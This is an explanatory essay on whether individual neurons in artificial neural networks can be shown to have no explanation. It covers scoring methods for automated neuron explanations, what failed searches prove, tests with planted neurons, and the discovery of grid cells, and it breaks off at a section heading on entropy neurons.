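# Can a neuron be shown to be unexplainable?

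## What is an explanation of a neuron?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many small units of arithmetic, its neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that reach it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function f, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero:

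activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b)

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs, and the neuron "fires" on an input when that number is high. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It adjusts them over many examples until the network as a whole does its task well, so nobody knows beforehand what a particular neuron will respond to. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, try to find out, and they often fail. Their method may have been too weak, or the neuron may have no explanation of the kind they were looking for. Anyone who wants to show that a neuron has no such explanation has to define "explanation" first.

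The numbers x₁, x₂ and so on come from earlier neurons, which get theirs from still earlier ones, back to the network's input. A neuron is therefore a function from that input to a single number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines an explanation as an approximation of this function that a human can interpret. It should let a reader tell which inputs give a high activation.

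### Inputs, effects and wiring

That definition covers only one of the things people want to know about a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops in a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text). The neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a running count of sentences. "It fires on full stops" is true in both cases, but it doesn't describe how the firing affects the rest of the network.

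Researchers have to interfere with a neuron to study its effects. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test what a neuron responds to separately from what it affects. In their observational test, an explanation is right if the neuron fires on all the inputs the explanation describes and on no others. In their intervention test, they run the model on a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with the one it has for a different year, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. An explanation can pass the observational test and fail the intervention test, since a network may carry information it never uses.

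One can also ask how the weights produce the firing. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out what hundreds of first-layer neurons in a small language model respond to, using only the weights and a single sample text. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) goes further and covers a whole network, which plays the video game Breakout. AI agents had to translate the network into ordinary Python code from its weights and the rules of the game, without running it. One agent's translation matched the network in every game state. This was an easy case, though, because another AI model had written the network's weights directly and set only 4% of them, whereas a network that learns the game by training ends up using nearly all of its weights.

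Most disputes over whether a neuron has an explanation concern inputs, so from here on "explanation" means a statement about which inputs make the neuron fire.

### Texts scored by prediction

The best-known attempt to explain every neuron in a language model is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.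 A second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, then used that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token in excerpts that had not been used to write it.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose a neuron has activations 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 on the five words "She left home on Tuesday". The explanation "days of the week" leads the simulator to predict firing only on the last word, so the correlation is 1 however strong the predicted firing is. The explanation "words about time and place" might lead it to predict equal firing on "home" and "Tuesday", which would lower the correlation to 0.61.

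*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on the method, describes a stricter way of scoring. Researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions, let the model run on, and measure how far its output shifts. They then compare this with the shift from replacing the activations with their average. A score of 1 means that the predictions left the output unchanged, and 0 means that they did no better than the average. This score takes the neuron's effects on the output into account, but it requires a lot of computation, so the OpenAI team relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

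GPT-2 XL has 307,200 such neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. OpenAI reports that "over 1,000" of them, about 0.3%, have explanations that score at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted 1,700 in the released data, nearer 0.6%, and found high error rates even among these when they audited a sample. The vast majority of neurons scored far below 0.8. In the tenth layer, the average score was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht.

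OpenAI's summary of the work gives one possible reason, that "neurons may have very complex behavior that is impossible to describe succinctly". It suggests that a neuron might be highly polysemantic, meaning that it responds to many unrelated things, or might respond to a single concept that humans do not understand or have no word for. Lee and colleagues attribute some of the failures to neurons that have no simple function and others to the method, which missed functions that were there. They do not say how many failures belong to each group, and this could not be determined from low scores alone.

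### Overlap scores for image neurons

Work on image networks began earlier and uses a score that is easier to compute by hand. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to concepts such as dog, wheel, kitchen, striped and red. Each unit in the networks they studied gives one activation for each region of the image. They set a cut-off for each unit so that only the highest 0.5% of its activations counted as firing, then compared the pixels where the unit fired with the pixels marked for each concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

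Suppose an image has five pixels, a neuron fires on pixels 1, 2 and 3, and the label "dog" covers pixels 2, 3 and 4. The two sets share two pixels and cover four in total, so the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. Pixel 5 is in neither set, so it doesn't affect the score. IoU penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. A label that covered all five pixels would score 3/5, and one that covered only pixel 2 would score 1/3.

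Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of a concept when the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's activation and the concept's label was above 0.04. If a unit fires on 100 pixels and the label covers 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels is enough. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that only a small fraction of units reached it even in the network with the best results.

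### Why every neuron has an explanation

No artificial neuron is unexplainable without qualification, even one with a score as low as these. The network's weights are stored in a file, so for any input one can start from the first layer, write out each multiplication and addition, and arrive at the neuron's activation. This gives a complete derivation for every input, and predictions made from it would get a perfect score on any sensible measure. The derivation can even be written in English, which has words for numbers and for multiplication.

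An explanation of a neuron that included every weight it depends on could be very long. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion weights, and a neuron in its last layer depends on nearly all of them. A person reading out one weight per second, without sleeping, would need about 47 years, not including time for the arithmetic.

Most people will object that this is not an explanation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) grant that the weights and elementary operations completely describe a network, but say that nobody they know feels they understand how such a network works. They consider compactness necessary for meaningful understanding, at least so far.

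The objection is fair, but it depends on an added condition that the explanation must be short or take a certain form. "Unexplainable" then means "without an explanation that meets the condition". Lillicrap and Kording suggest that if understanding a trained network turns out to be impossible, researchers may want to look for ways to prove it. They would have to state the condition before they could begin such a proof.

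### The claim that can be true or false

Written down in full, the claim is this:

> For neuron n, no explanation in language L, of length at most k, scores at least s on the inputs D.

A neuron n is unexplainable relative to the standard (L, k, s, D) if S(n, E, D) < s for every explanation E in L with |E| ≤ k, where S is the score. Here n is one unit in one trained network. Further training changes the weights and so gives a different function, and the result for the old function does not carry over to the new one.

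A toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how much an explanation depends on the language and length allowed. The inputs are six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, so it is plainly a "pet" neuron. But suppose the language has only the nouns "dog", "cat" and "animal", which can be joined with "or", and the length budget k limits an explanation to one noun. "Dog" covers two of the three firing pictures and nothing else, so its IoU is 2/3. "Cat" gets 1/3. "Animal" covers all six pictures and gets 3/6.

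Set s at 0.6 and "dog" passes, so the neuron has an explanation. Set s at 0.7 and nothing passes, so the neuron is unexplainable relative to the new standard. The neuron is the same in both cases, and so are the pictures and the available explanations. Starting from the stricter threshold, a change to any of the other parts can turn the verdict round again:

| Nouns in L | Budget k | Inputs D | Threshold s | Best explanation and its IoU | Unexplainable relative to this standard? |
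|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, animal | 1 noun | all six | 0.6 | dog, 0.67 | no |
| dog, cat, animal | 1 noun | all six | 0.7 | dog, 0.67 | yes |
| dog, cat, animal | 2 nouns | all six | 0.7 | dog or cat, 1 | no |
| dog, cat, animal, pet | 1 noun | all six | 0.7 | pet, 1 | no |
| dog, cat, animal | 1 noun | all but the cat | 0.7 | dog, 1 | no |

Bau and colleagues note that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors in every network, but the ranking of the networks stays stable. So changing the threshold s may change whether a single neuron counts as a detector without changing how two networks compare.

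A threshold also means little until one has chosen a score. Recall, the share of firing inputs that an explanation covers, gives "animal" a perfect 1 for the pet neuron because it does not penalise breadth. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by taking a good explanation and either removing half of the inputs it covered or doubling its coverage with random inputs. A sound score should drop in both cases. Only five passed, including IoU and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when they computed it on a sample in which half the inputs were the neuron's strongest and half were random. Doubling the coverage then lowered the score for only about 60% of neurons, compared with more than 99% under ordinary sampling. The OpenAI figure of over 1,000 neurons at 0.8 rests on the same kind of mixed sample.

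The language L consists of the permitted statements and a fixed rule for turning each one into predictions. Network Dissection permits 1,197 single concepts, and human labels supply the predictions. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) permits logical formulas that combine such concepts with "and", "or" and "not". For Bills and colleagues, the statements are short English texts and a simulator turns them into predictions, so changing the simulator changes the language even if the texts stay the same. English needs such a rule because phrases can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example of "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. What L leaves out also affects a unit's score. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept people understand will score badly if their image collection has no label for that concept.

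Without the limit k on length, the claim that a neuron is unexplainable tends to be false for uninteresting reasons. The weights are one long explanation, and on a finite set of inputs, a list of the inputs that make the neuron fire is another. Raising the limit on the length of logical formulas can never lower the best score, because shorter formulas are still allowed. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* found that scores kept rising as it raised the limit, with diminishing returns after length 10. A neuron that no formula of length 3 explains may therefore well be explained by one of length 10.

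The inputs D are the easiest part to overlook. Much of the early work looked only at a neuron's strongest activations, but *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that these account for a very small percentage of the neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind weaker activations are often very different. An explanation that is excellent on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can therefore be useless on the others. OpenAI similarly warns that its own explanations describe correlations, so even one with a high score could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test.

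### "No explanation" covers all of them

Once the standard is fixed, a single statement in L that is within the budget and scores at least s on D is enough to show that a neuron has an explanation. Anyone can compute the score, and it doesn't matter how the statement was found. Showing that the neuron has no explanation takes much more evidence, because every statement in L within the budget must score below s, including those nobody has thought of.

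In a small language, every possible explanation can be checked. Network Dissection scores each unit against all 1,197 of its labels. If even the best label falls short, the unit is unexplainable in that language, but only by explanations one concept long and on the images tested. English has too many possible explanations to check them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and if only one in a billion made sense, 10⁷¹ would remain.

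Bills and colleagues tried at most a handful of the possible explanations for each neuron. The roughly 306,000 neurons that fell short of 0.8 are unexplained, but that result depends on the search so far as well as on the neurons. Lee and colleagues took a random sample of neurons from the same model and changed only the layout of the prompt that asks for an explanation. With GPT-3.5 writing the explanations, the average score rose from 0.096 to 0.125.

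## What does a failed search show?

Bills and colleagues found no good explanation for about 306,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The more likely their search was to find good explanations if they existed, the stronger the evidence that these neurons have none.

Philosophers of science illustrate the point with a fishing net. Someone drags a net with ten-centimetre holes through a lake, and every fish in the catch is longer than ten centimetres. The catch would look the same even if the lake were also full of small fish, because they would swim out through the holes. So it is no evidence that the lake has no small fish. If the holes were one centimetre wide, the same catch would be good evidence of that.

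According to what philosophers call the law of likelihood, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. A failed search is therefore evidence of absence if the search would probably have found its target had there been one. The slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is right only about searches that would have failed either way.

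Either some explanation of a neuron meets the chosen standard or none does. The power of a search method is the probability that it finds such an explanation when one exists. If the method never reports an explanation that fails the standard, the search is certain to fail when no explanation exists. When one does exist, the search fails with probability 1 − power. At a power of 0.6, failure is therefore 2.5 times as probable without an explanation as with one. At 0.95 it is 20 times as probable, and at zero it is equally probable in both cases.

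How probable an explanation is after the failure also depends on how probable it was before. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(exists | failure) = P(exists) × (1 − power) / [P(exists) × (1 − power) + P(none exists)]

Suppose a researcher starts out 70% confident that a neuron has an explanation, and a method with a power of 0.6 fails to find it. The probability that an explanation exists drops to (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28/0.58, or 0.48. If the method has a power of 0.95, the probability drops to 0.035/0.335, or 0.10. Someone who started out 95% confident would still be at 0.49 after the stronger search, so two people who agree completely about the search can still disagree about whether the neuron has an explanation.

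### Repeated failures

Searching many times can make up for low power if the searches fail independently of one another. Two independent methods, each with a power of 0.6, both miss an existing explanation with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and five all miss it with probability of about 0.01.

Similar methods do not fail independently. Suppose that every method in a family misses the same quarter of existing explanations, and that each method finds 80% of the rest. Each method then has a power of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, meaning that it finds 60% of the explanations that exist. But after several methods have failed, further failures add almost no evidence that a neuron is unexplainable, because they only rule out explanations that these methods can find.

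| Failed searches | P(exists) if the methods are independent | P(exists) if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| any number more | approaches 0 | stays at about 0.37 |

Many existing methods collect the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly and ask a model what those inputs share. Oikarinen and Weng note that MILAN, a method for describing neurons in image networks, uses the top 15 images, and that another method, CLIP-Dissect, uses the top 100. Both are likely to miss a rule that doesn't show in the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. A second failed search adds the most evidence when its method works differently from the first, so it helps to know where searches go wrong.

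### How a search can miss an explanation

A search may fail because the explainer, the model that writes the explanation, isn't good enough. The average score of OpenAI's explanations rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to an explanation and revised it using the neuron's activations on them. The score also rose with more capable explainers, though only slowly, as Atkinson and Feucht note. GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than humans did. So at least some neurons had better explanations than the ones the original search found.

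The explanation also depends on how the prompt is written. The OpenAI prompt lists every token with its activation next to it. Lee and colleagues instead showed the plain text, followed by a list of the words that strongly activated the neuron. For one neuron in layer 36, this changed GPT-3.5's answer from "words related to financial markets and economic conditions" to "prepositions, specifically the preposition 'to'", and the average rating rose from 1.4 to 4.8 out of 5. The excerpts were presumably about finance, and the neuron was responding to a word that could appear in any text.

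With GPT-4 as the explainer, the choice of prompt made no significant difference, and random neurons scored about 0.12 on average with every prompt. The search may have found everything there was to find in these neurons, but the same result would also occur if something other than the explainer had become the main limit on the scores.

One possible cause of a failed search is the predictor, the model or person that turns an explanation into predicted activations. Suppose a neuron fires on one input in a hundred, always with the same strength, and an explanation states its rule exactly. The predictor applies the rule correctly to 95% of the inputs on which the neuron fires and to 95% of the others. Out of 10,000 inputs, it will predict firing on 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and on 495 of the 9,900 where it doesn't. The correlation between predicted and real activations is then only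 0.38, far short of 0.8, even though the explanation is correct.

Actual predictors make mistakes. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI's simulators got better with size but did not reach human performance. The explanations are also hard to apply. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of them, as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. People make mistakes too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared descriptions of neurons in two image networks, first with an automatic predictor and then with paid online raters, who marked which images contained the described concept. Scores were lower with human raters, perhaps because of errors in their labels, but the ranking of the description methods stayed the same. Noisy predictions may therefore be good enough to compare two methods but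 still mislead about whether a particular neuron passes a threshold.

The predictor is part of the explanation language, so a neuron whose correct description scores 0.38 may be unexplainable by a standard that includes that predictor. But few people would be interested in this fact, since a better predictor would reverse it.

The search may also have used the wrong inputs. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could work out the rules behind a large set of functions whose rules were already known. Some of the functions imitate neurons. They take a word and return a high number if it relates to a certain concept, such as road transport. The model could test any words, and it tended to start with simple ones such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. GPT-4 had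 a success rate of 0.56 on these functions. When it was given ten words, two of which related to the concept, the rate rose to 0.89, whether or not it could also run further tests of its own. The explainer was the same in each case, so most of the earlier failures must have come from the choice of inputs.

In that experiment, somebody knew the concept and could supply two good examples. For a real neuron, good examples must already be in the collection of texts or images, which may contain none if the neuron responds to something rare.

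### Looking only at the strongest activations

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much a method misses by using only a neuron's strongest inputs. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, they set neurons to zero one at a time and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of how far its answers are from the right ones) on each image. They then sorted the images by how strongly the neuron fired on them and added up the changes, starting with the strongest.

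| Share of images, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect, average of all layers |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (as many as MILAN uses) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (as many as CLIP-Dissect uses) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

Strong activations matter more per image than weak ones, but most of a neuron's effect comes from images that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect don't use. In the first layer, the top 10% of images account for 12% of the effect, only slightly more than the 10% they would account for if all images mattered equally.

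Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron's whole range of activations with a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation. A model first estimates how likely each concept is to be present in each image. A fitting procedure then finds a small set of weights that predicts the neuron's activations from these estimates. It adds concepts one by one, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough. One explanation begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". Neuron 136 in the last group of layers fires strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dog-like animals. A method that uses only the images that activate the neuron most would miss the animals.

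When Oikarinen and Weng replaced neurons' activations with predictions from the explanations, linear explanations scored more than three times as high as those of earlier methods. Not all of this gain comes from looking at weaker activations, because a linear explanation, which is a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, is also longer and more expressive. *Beyond Top Activations* makes a fairer comparison because its human study used only simple explanations. Raters judged five methods on 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of two networks. The linear method did best even in its simple form, and the paper suggests this is because it was the only one designed to explain the entire range of activations. The other methods tended to produce descriptions that were too specific.

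More recent methods try to fix several of these weaknesses at once. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an AI agent that explains a language model's features, which are patterns of activity that may involve many neurons. The agent can sample inputs from across the range of activations, look for similar inputs on which the feature does not fire, and score and revise its own draft explanations. But the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced both the explanations and the evaluations. Oikarinen and Weng advise against this because a predictor that shares the explainer's misunderstanding of a concept will give a wrong explanation a good score.

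### Measuring power with planted neurons

Searches miss explanations, and to apply Bayes' rule to a failed search, we need to know how often. We can estimate this by running the method on planted neurons, which are test neurons built to follow a known rule. The share of planted rules that the method recovers is an estimate of its power.

The OpenAI team made 19 such tests, which they called neuron puzzles. Each is a handmade pattern of activations that follows a rule chosen in advance. In one, the neuron fires only on years that are historically wrong. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write three explanations of this puzzle with each of their prompts. With OpenAI's original prompt, all three wrongly described the neuron as responding to years in historical events in general. With the prompt that lists the strongly firing words, all three were right. The results were the same for a neuron that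 fires on language about stopping or preventing something, but only when it is negated, as in "didn't stop". If these had been real neurons, a search using the original prompt would have left both unexplained, even though a better prompt explained them.

Nineteen puzzles are too few to measure power well. If a method solves 12 of them, its estimated power is 0.63, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.81. With a starting probability of 0.7, the probability that an explanation exists after a failed search could then be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.58. High power takes even more puzzles to establish. To show with 95% confidence that its power is at least 0.95, a method would have to solve 59 puzzles out of 59.

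Schwettmann and colleagues built more than 2,000 functions, including mathematical formulas, operations on strings of letters, and factual relations such as that between a country and its capital. Some have added noise or exceptions, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It usually did worse on complicated functions than simple ones, and it could miss an exception that affected only a small part of the inputs.

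The result also depended heavily on what counted as success. For the string functions, the agent had to describe each function both in computer code and in words. The code reproduced the function exactly in 23% of cases. When another model used the descriptions in words to pick the right example out of three, its success rate was 0.82. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, and even a vague description can rule out the two wrong examples. So for the same agent and functions, one could put the power at 0.23 or 0.82. After a failed search, the probability that an explanation exists is 0.64 with the first figure and 0.30 with the second. Power, like unexplainability, is only defined relative to a standard, so it has to be measured with the standard that the final claim will use.

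These figures also apply only to the language models of 2023. A search with a newer model needs a new measurement, and a failed search from 2023 is no more informative now that models are better.

Atkinson and Feucht report a higher rate for SASC, a method that summarises the short phrases to which a text-processing unit responds most. It recovered 88% of the known rules in one test, and about 67% when its developers restricted the texts it could use or added a lot of noise. They suspect that even the restricted test was too easy, because the texts SASC searched came from the same dataset as the rules.

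### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording tried something similar on a whole system in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors found in early home computers and game consoles, and treated it as if it were a brain. Engineers designed the chip and know what each part does, so an explanation exists. Its "behaviours" were three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

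Jonas and Kording then applied standard methods from neuroscience. They removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study an animal with a damaged brain region, and found some whose removal stopped one game, such as Donkey Kong, from starting but left the others running. These transistors carry out small logical steps that the game happens to need, and none of them is specific to that game. The researchers also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they have no direct role in setting it. The methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

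The study shows that a range of respected methods can all fail on a system that has a complete explanation. It also has an advantage over puzzles, because nobody designed the chip to be a test for neuroscientists. But it doesn't yield a number for use in Bayes' rule, and it concerns a part's function in the whole system, not only which inputs make it fire.

### Planted neurons may be too easy

Someone writes the rule for each planted neuron before building it, so the rule is short, uses concepts that people have words for, and can be stated in the explanation language. A trained neuron's explanation, if it has one, may be harder to state. For example, it may combine four conditions with an exception, or involve a concept that takes a paragraph to describe. Trained neurons may also fire weakly on many inputs outside their main rule, while a planted neuron can follow its rule exactly.

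Suppose a method finds 95% of the simple explanations of the kind that people plant but only 20% of awkward ones. Tests on planted neurons will estimate its power at 0.95, and after a failed search the probability that the neuron has an explanation will seem to be 0.10. If half of real neurons' explanations are awkward, the method's true power is 0.575 and the true probability is 0.50. The tests overestimate the power because the planted neurons are not a representative sample of real explainable neurons.

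Planted neurons are still useful, because a method that misses even the simple rules can't support a claim that no explanation exists. Some puzzles are also probably harder than the average real neuron, since many neurons may respond to a single word, which is easier to spot than a wrong date. But reports of measured power should describe what was planted, and tests are more convincing when they include noise, exceptions and mixtures, as some functions in *FIND* do.

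According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons, and adjusted the weights to make each direction easier to explain. These directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The explainer and simulator could therefore produce high scores in that layer, which makes it harder to attribute all of the low scores to their limitations. However, the procedure favoured directions that worked well with that explainer and simulator.

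### Explanations that only seem to work

The calculations so far assume that a search has no false finds. Suppose instead that it reports an explanation for 20% of the neurons that have none. A failure is then less informative, because the search no longer fails on every neuron without an explanation. If the starting probability is 0.7 and the power is 0.6, the probability of an explanation after a failure is 0.54 instead of 0.48. When the search reports an explanation, there is now a 12.5% chance that none exists.

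Huang and colleagues tested how trustworthy Bills and colleagues' successful explanations were, using a random sample of 300 from the 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that it covers and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fires on them. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fires, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covers those. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

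On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the examples that its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired. The F1 score, which combines these two figures and is 1 for a perfect explanation, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real ones did contain information. But a neuron supposedly for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. Within the sample, a higher original score did not mean a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1).

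The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

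The audit is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as firing. A score of 0.8 was only meant to show that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. An explanation could be right about those and still do badly in the audit because of weak activations elsewhere. That would explain some of the low coverage of 50%, but not why the neuron doesn't fire on "Thursday".

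Huang and colleagues tested interventions on tasks that depend on a concept, such as converting miles to kilometres or putting a verb into the past tense. On most tasks, intervening on neurons whose explanations mention the concept changed the model's answers about as often as intervening on randomly chosen neurons. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations follow the relevant words had much larger effects, but it took hundreds of them, and the study found no task in which a single neuron changed the answer. These results show that the explanations are a poor guide to which neurons to edit, though they don't refute the explanations as descriptions of which inputs activate the neurons.

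Other common checks are also too easy to pass. One is to show people the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, so descriptions that are far too broad can pass. They also insist on testing an explanation on different inputs from those used to write it. This matters more when a method tries more explanations. If it tries a thousand and keeps the best, some will fit the first set of inputs by luck, and only new inputs will reveal that.

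Another check is to run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), using language models whose weights were random numbers. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into a larger number of features, few of which are active at any one time. They then had a language model explain and score the features. The scores were similar to those for trained models.

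Explanations of features in a random network can be correct. Text has structure of its own, and a network with random weights still maps different words to different numbers, so a feature may well fire on one particular word and nothing else. "Fires on this word" is then a correct explanation, but its high score doesn't show that the network learned something. Random networks are a useful baseline for claims about unexplainability. If a search explains 30% of the units in a trained network and 30% in a random one, it may be finding only the simple features that exist in any network, and it may have little power to find anything that training produced.

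### Noise in brain cells

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they try to predict the activity of brain cells, but with a complication that artificial neurons do not have. A brain cell responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Part of the response depends on the picture (the signal) and part varies from one showing to the next (the noise). Even a perfect model of the signal can't predict the noise, so there is a limit on the correlation that any model can reach, called the noise ceiling. If the researchers average the response over n showings, the limit is

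highest possible correlation = √( V_signal / (V_signal + V_noise / n) )

where V stands for the variance of each part. If signal and noise vary equally and there is only one showing, the limit is 0.71. Averaging over nine showings raises it to 0.95. A model that reaches 0.70 on single showings has therefore found nearly everything there is to find about that cell, although 0.70 may look mediocre.

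A deterministic artificial neuron always gives the same activation for the same network input. V_noise is therefore zero and the limit is 1, so randomness in the neuron can't account for a score of 0.15. Like noise, the predictor's errors can lower the score, as in the example where a correct explanation scored only 0.38, but a better predictor removes that limit. A neuroscientist can stop looking for a better model once the current one reaches the noise ceiling. A low score for an artificial neuron means that there is more to predict, but it doesn't show whether a short explanation could predict it.

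## What were neurons that once resisted explanation doing?

Researchers have sometimes found a simple rule for cells or neurons that had puzzled researchers for years. These cases are the main reason to suspect that a better search would explain a neuron that is still unexplained. How strongly they support that suspicion depends on what the researchers changed to find the rule.

### Grid cells and the size of the box

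The first case comes from rats. Since 1971, neuroscientists have known that the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, contains place cells, which fire only when the animal is in a certain spot. May-Britt and Edvard Moser wanted to know where these cells get their information. They cut connections inside the hippocampus that they thought carried it, but the place cells kept working. The information probably came from outside the hippocampus, so they began recording in the entorhinal cortex, which has strong direct connections to it.

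Other people had recorded there before. The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery recalls in *Unweaving the Cognitive Map* that in 1994 she saw cells that looked like place cells, except that each had several firing spots, almost circular and evenly spaced. She thought "how odd" and moved on. Norwegian SciTech News' *Nobel lectures touch on central discoveries and tantalizing findings* (2014) reports how Edvard Moser described his team's discovery in his Nobel lecture. In the first box, the firing spots were already distinct and regularly spaced, but the team couldn't yet make sense of the regularity. When the rats ran around in a larger box, the spots formed a hexagonal grid that covered the whole floor. The team published the pattern in 2005 and called the cells grid cells.

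The size of the box matters because a small one holds too few of a grid cell's firing spots to reveal the grid. According to Redish's *Through the Grid, a Window on Cognition*, the firing spots of one grid cell lie about 50 cm apart. In a grid of equilateral triangles with sides of length d, each spot accounts for (√3/2)d² of floor, which is 0.22 square metres here. A box one metre square would therefore contain four or five spots on average, and a round one two metres across would contain about fourteen. A complete hexagon with its centre takes seven. *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development* (2023) describes enclosures that were too small to reveal a grid but large enough to reveal single spots, where the cells' firing maps showed between one and three.

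In a small box, "fires in these three places" fits the recordings as well as "fires at the corners of a triangular grid", but only the second predicts anything about the rest of the floor. It needs four numbers: the grid's spacing, its orientation, and the two coordinates of one spot. The grid explanation also led to predictions about other rooms. *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* (2014) reports that the grid covers every environment the animal visits and stays stable between visits. Grid cells come in groups with the same spacing, and the grids within a group generally keep their positions relative to each other from room to room. If the spots of two such cells lie 10 cm apart in one room, they should lie about 10 cm apart in another.

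The grid doesn't account for everything these cells do. In the deeper layers of the region, firing often also depends on the direction of the animal's head. The whole grid expands temporarily when the animal enters a new environment. The 2005 recordings suggested that the pattern persists in darkness, but it doesn't in all animals. *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing in the Mouse* (2016) reports recordings from 277 grid cells in total darkness. The regular pattern broke down, even in mice that had been in the same dark enclosure at least four times.

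The rule also doesn't explain what produces the grid or what it is for. Moser and Moser point out in *Discovering grid cells* that the rat's surroundings contain no hexagonal pattern, so the brain must generate it. One proposal is that grid cells keep track of the animal's position by adding up its movements. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (2024) says there is reason to think this process is more widely distributed in the brain.

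The Mosers changed only one of the four parts of a standard, the inputs D. A triangular grid is an old and simple concept that anyone could have proposed in 1994, and Jeffery had noticed the even spacing. Nobody had searched hard for a rule and failed, so the case is weaker evidence against trusting a thorough failed search than it may seem.

### Entropy neurons

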